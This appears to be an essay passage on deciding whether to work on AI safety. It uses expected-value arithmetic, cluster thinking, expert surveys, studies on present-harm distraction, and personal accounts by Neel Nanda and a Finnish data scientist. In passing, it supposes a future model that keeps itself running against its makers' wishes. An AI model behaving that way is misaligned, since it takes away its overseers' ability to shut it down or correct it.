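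The comparison also slightly overstates the case for neglected causes. The 20 per cent was the engineer's credence before she knew how the world had reacted. If the world had taken the danger seriously, and the field were therefore ten times larger, that reaction would have raised her credence. On the more realistic of the earlier assumptions, her credence would be 29 per cent after acceptance and 15 per cent after dismissal. The gain from dismissal is then 10 × 15 ÷ 29, or about fivefold. If the world dismisses nearly all false alarms, acceptance would have raised her credence to 71 per cent, and the gain is less than twofold.

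If the AI safety field had 100 workers when somebody first considered joining and has about 1,100 now, then by the inverse rule one more worker adds an eleventh as much as before. But researchers can now experiment on capable systems, and several members of Congress want advice on AI bills. If these changes make each worker three times as effective, a newcomer today adds 3 ÷ 11, or about a quarter, as much as a newcomer did then, which may still be a great deal. The amount of safety work needed may also grow with the amount of AI that companies build, in which case the field is less crowded than its headcount implies.

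### Is this Pascal's mugging?

Some people suspect a trick when an argument multiplies a modest probability by an enormous loss. Philosophers call the trick Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a mugger with no weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a magical reward. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, so the mugger raises the reward until its value, multiplied by the tiny probability that he will deliver it, exceeds the value of the wallet. A person who always maximises expected value would have to hand over the wallet, and would have to do the same for any other mugger who made such a promise.

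Huw Price considers this objection in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, where he argues that warnings of worse disasters need less evidence. He accepts that somebody could abuse this principle to block almost anything by describing a big enough disaster. But he thinks the objection is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities that people give for an AI disaster "are very far from tiny". His reply is fair for any figure in the engineer's range. People reasonably insure their houses against fire even when the chance of one in a given year is below 1 per cent.

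A better version of the objection is that one person can make too little difference. Suppose 1,100 safety workers together lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. Each worker's average share is then about 1 in 110,000. With eight billion people alive, that equals about 73,000 lives saved in expectation, and a newcomer who achieves a hundredth of the average would still save about 730. One chance in 110,000 is small, but an American voter's chance of deciding a presidential election is usually far smaller, and voting is not obviously foolish. A thousand safety workers or a few million voters can together noticeably change the outcome, whereas a million people who gave their wallets to Pascal's mugger would almost certainly get nothing back. The weak point in the calculation is the assumed reduction of one percentage point, which nobody has measured.

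The reasoning does come close to a mugging when people stop caring what the probability is. *You’re allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, a post on LessWrong, describes a safety researcher who was fairly sure that developers would give AI the right aims without any special effort. People he told asked whether he was really more than 99 per cent sure, and whether he shouldn't keep working for the remaining 1 per cent. The post's writer agreed that 1 per cent of something huge is still huge, but thought people should notice when their top priority has become perhaps a hundred times less important. Other problems might then matter more, such as who controls powerful AI and how to keep it secure. Several commenters thought that nobody should be 99 per cent sure.

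### One long calculation or several rough ones?

Even when the probabilities aren't tiny, the calculation can depend on how much extra work would lower the risk, which nobody knows. Charity evaluators estimate that handing out mosquito nets saves a child's life for roughly every $5,000 spent. If an extra $1 billion of AI safety work lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it saves eight million lives in expectation, at $125 each. If it lowers the chance by only 0.001 percentage points, each life costs $12,500, and nets would save more lives for the same money. The engineer has no experiment or past record she can use to judge which figure is closer.

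In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), the charity evaluator's co-founder Holden Karnofsky distinguished two ways of handling such comparisons. Sequence thinking means combining a best guess on each question into a single calculation and accepting the result. Cluster thinking means looking at the decision from several separate perspectives and weighing their conclusions, while limiting the influence of any very uncertain perspective.

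He compared a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help people to colonise space. A sequence thinker estimates the good each does per dollar, then reduces the estimate for each reason to doubt it. The space charity's estimate is cut by 95 per cent for speculative guesses, 75 per cent for doubts about the organisation, 80 per cent because experts prefer the vaccination charity, and 95 per cent because charities like the vaccination one have a better record. That leaves 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.05 of the original estimate, or one part in 8,000. The vaccination charity's estimate is halved twice, which leaves a quarter. The space charity still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, and someone who counts trillions of future people can easily reach a figure like that.

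A cluster thinker counts the space charity's calculation as one point in the charity's favour. The experts, the track record and the quality of the organisation all favour vaccination, so the cluster thinker chooses vaccination. An uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another counts for no more than an uncertain argument that it is ten times as good.

Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for choosing what to do, mainly because a single missing or badly estimated number can ruin a long calculation. His example is Hanson's case for having one's body frozen after death in the hope of future revival. Hanson listed ten conditions and gave each a probability between 50 and 80 per cent. If just one of those probabilities should have been 1 in 100,000, the final estimate is far too high. Karnofsky also imagines a drunk person who works out that jumping from a height has a high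 expected value. It would be wiser for that person to do nothing unusual until sober than to just adjust the numbers, because the same impaired mind would be choosing the adjustments.

But he wanted people to keep making long calculations. He thought that most of the world sticks too closely to what seems normal, and that step-by-step reasoning is how people find important ideas they would miss by following convention. He at first resisted effective altruists' views about which global catastrophes were most worrying, because they looked like naive chains of logic, but he later decided that people had researched them much more thoroughly than he had realised. He thought an argument deserves more weight as people check its parts and reach the same conclusion in other ways.

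Cluster thinking gives the engineer different answers about whether to read more and whether to leave her profession. Her own calculation, many AI researchers and ordinary prudence all support reading more. Only the calculation clearly supports leaving. Her lack of relevant training counts against it, as does the poor record of people who have drastically changed their lives because of a predicted catastrophe. But somebody who limits the weight of every uncertain argument may never respond to a problem that is a thousand times as important as the others. Karnofsky also admits that cluster thinkers find it hard to explain their weights, which makes it hard for anyone else to spot a mistake.

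She also has to choose among dangers from AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked, from 24 kinds of AI risk, the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were picked by 26.8 per cent, the centralisation of power by 23.5 per cent and disinformation by 22.1 per cent. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have been picked by about 12.5 per cent, so even the top risk got only about twice that. This disagreement is a reason to look for work that would help against several dangers. A civil engineer, for example, could help protect water systems and power stations from AI-assisted attacks, which would be useful whether the attacker is a criminal, a government or an AI system out of control.

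### Does worrying about catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics think attention to AI catastrophe is itself harmful because it draws attention and money away from problems AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and invasions of privacy. *Nature* made this argument in a June 2023 editorial.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out in steps. Talk of existential risk is supposed to increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy discussions, and lead companies and politicians to concentrate on the future. These effects are then supposed to distract people from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that warnings caused the rise. They think it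 simpler to suppose that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the warnings. They also point out that more investment could pay for work on present and future problems alike. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.)

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three experiments that tested part of the argument with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The threat headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Those headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever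 they had read.

One contrary result came from the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the third and largest experiment found no such drop. The experiments also measured opinions soon after people had read a few headlines, while the critics are at least as worried about what legislators and donors do.

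The evidence on legislators and donors is thinner, but most of it also counts against the argument. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of publicity about extinction, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as extreme risks. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. However, at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four discussions of risk covered extreme dangers and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness.

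The critics are right that one person's attention is limited. If the engineer spends an evening on AI takeover, she can't spend it on biased hiring software. The same is true of an evening spent on malaria or with her children, so limited attention gives her a reason to compare the two problems but no special reason to avoid either.

### Working on a view one doubts

A person who thinks the danger is probably unreal can still have good reason to investigate it. Lewis (*In defence of epistemic modesty*, 2017) accepts this even though he argues for deferring to experts on almost everything. If everyone deferred, nobody would look for new evidence and mistakes would last indefinitely. He thinks someone can believe the experts are wrong and collect evidence against them, while recognising that the experts are more likely to be right. The effort is worthwhile because if many people do this, one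 of them may find a better answer.

Suppose 100 researchers could each follow a different line of enquiry with a 2 per cent chance of success. Each will probably fail, but if the lines are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If they all defer to the majority and follow the single most promising line, which has a 5 per cent chance of success, their joint chance is no higher than that.

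Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who disagreed with most of his profession about monetary policy. Sumner saw himself as a "worker ant" whose job was to reach his own conclusions and nudge economics towards the truth. Writing for Econlib (2017), he compared this with financial markets, which are efficient only because traders judge for themselves. Yet he said that if he were made dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy rather than his own, because an outsider would see no reason to prefer his view to that of an opponent such as Paul Krugman.

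Sumner's rule helps the engineer because it separates investigating an idea from imposing it. Her impression can guide what she studies and which objections she raises, but she should go by her all-things-considered belief when she considers restricting other people's freedom or staking her family's savings.

A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated a crowd whose members guess a cow's weight one after another. Each guess mixes the crowd's average so far with the person's own observation. The more people defer to the average, the more slowly it approaches the true weight. For example, suppose the first person guesses 100 kilograms too high, and the next 99 all observe the weight correctly. If nobody defers, the final average is 1 kilogram too high. If the crowd's average makes up half of each later guess, the final average is about 11 kilograms too high, and if it makes up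 90 per cent, about 66 kilograms. People can avoid this by announcing their own observations instead.

Many people would struggle to spend years on an idea they expect to be wrong. Lewis suspects that groundbreaking researchers may have to be overconfident, and suggests leaving the final weighing of evidence to more level-headed people.

### Two people who tried to make up their minds

In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Neel Nanda describes almost giving up on the field because he thought he had to settle everything first. As a mathematics student he found the basic argument plausible, but he also had the option of a safe and enjoyable career in finance. When people told him to form his own inside view, he took this to mean that he had to work out, alone and before graduating, whether the danger was real and which research would reduce it. Experts disagreed about both, and the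 task made him so anxious that he avoided the subject.

He got past this by taking a year out to intern with three groups doing AI safety or related research. He could go back to finance if the internships went badly, so he was risking about a year. He then joined Anthropic to study what happens inside AI models, though he still had large gaps in his understanding and relied on other people's judgement to fill them. The interviewer Robert Wiblin later introduced him, at 26, as the leader of a safety team at Google DeepMind.

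Nanda concluded that people can act without a complete view of their own, and he deferred to others a lot when he made big decisions. Doctoral students take years to develop such a view of a narrow subject, and he thought existential risk was a harder question than most thesis topics. He also thought that the world's dismissal of AI safety was "worth taking seriously", and that nobody should devote their life to a strange idea without careful thought.

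A data scientist in Finland, who wrote about her experience in 2022, had a master's degree in machine learning and several years in the industry. She helped run a local effective altruism group and felt she ought to have an opinion on AI safety. At first she told people she didn't know enough. Later she decided she wasn't talented enough to work on the problem anyway, and then that "AI" must mean something different to her friends than it did at her job. She eventually recognised all of these as ways to avoid the question. She read the two best-known books on the subject and took a course. She found one book much more credible than the other, but she still couldn't say whether the danger deserved priority.

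When she asked her friends what had convinced them, most said they had started reading about the subject because they had always found it important. She also noticed that she had begun to perform in discussions, using the right vocabulary and hiding her doubts. Either conclusion frightened her, because most of her colleagues and teachers were wrong if the danger was real, and she might have to leave a movement she loved if it wasn't. She asked her friends whether they would still like her if she decided that AI safety was unimportant, and they said yes. She didn't reach a settled opinion, but resolved to keep estimating how important the problem was before letting herself care about it.

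Nanda and the data scientist were both anxious and uncertain, but he tried the work while still unsure, whereas she tried to become sure first. His approach worked better for him, though he had no established career to protect and had a good job to fall back on. Stories like his are also easier to find, because someone who took the same year out, disliked the work and went into finance would be less likely to write about it. The data scientist's account is a warning that friendships can affect a person's opinion without their noticing. It may help to ask friends about this directly.

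### Writing it down

The engineer can do most of what these accounts recommend on a single page. She should start by writing down her own impression, before she asks anyone else. Nanda suggests setting a timer for an hour, writing out the case for working on AI safety, and then challenging every part that seems doubtful. She can also date the page and give each step of the argument a probability.

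Next the engineer can list whose judgement she relies on for each step, and why. Nanda's test for trusting people is whether they would find out if they were wrong. He is more willing to disagree with moral philosophers than with mathematicians, because a faulty proof usually gets caught and a faulty moral theory may not. He would trust a mathematics professor about mathematics but not about how best to teach it. If several people on her list learned what they know from the same book or colleague, she should note that too.

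She should then write down in advance what would change her mind and by how much. Suppose her credence is 9 per cent. She might plan to raise it to 25 per cent if, within three years, independent testers find a model that can keep itself running against its makers' wishes, and to lower it to 4 per cent if they look hard and find none. The average of these two figures, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, should equal her current credence. If she thinks the first result is 24 per cent likely, the average is 0.24 × 25 + 0.76 × 4, or about 9 per cent, so her plan is consistent. If she thinks it is 60 per cent likely, the average is almost 17 per cent, and she should either raise her current credence or plan to react less.

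Then she can act, starting with steps she can reverse. She could give for one year instead of making a lifelong pledge, or take a short course while keeping her job. A trial is especially valuable before she changes career, because she doesn't know whether she would be good at the new work. Suppose she values a successful change at $500,000, counting the good it would do, and the cost of changing at $200,000. If she has a 30 per cent chance of being suited to the work, changing at once is worth 0.3 × 500,000 − 200,000, a loss of $50,000. Suppose instead that three months of unpaid leave, at a cost of $15,000, would show her whether she is suited, and she would move only if she is. That plan is worth 0.3 × (500,000 − 200,000) − 15,000, a gain of $75,000. If the trial shows she isn't suited, she has lost three months' pay and can go back to designing bridges.
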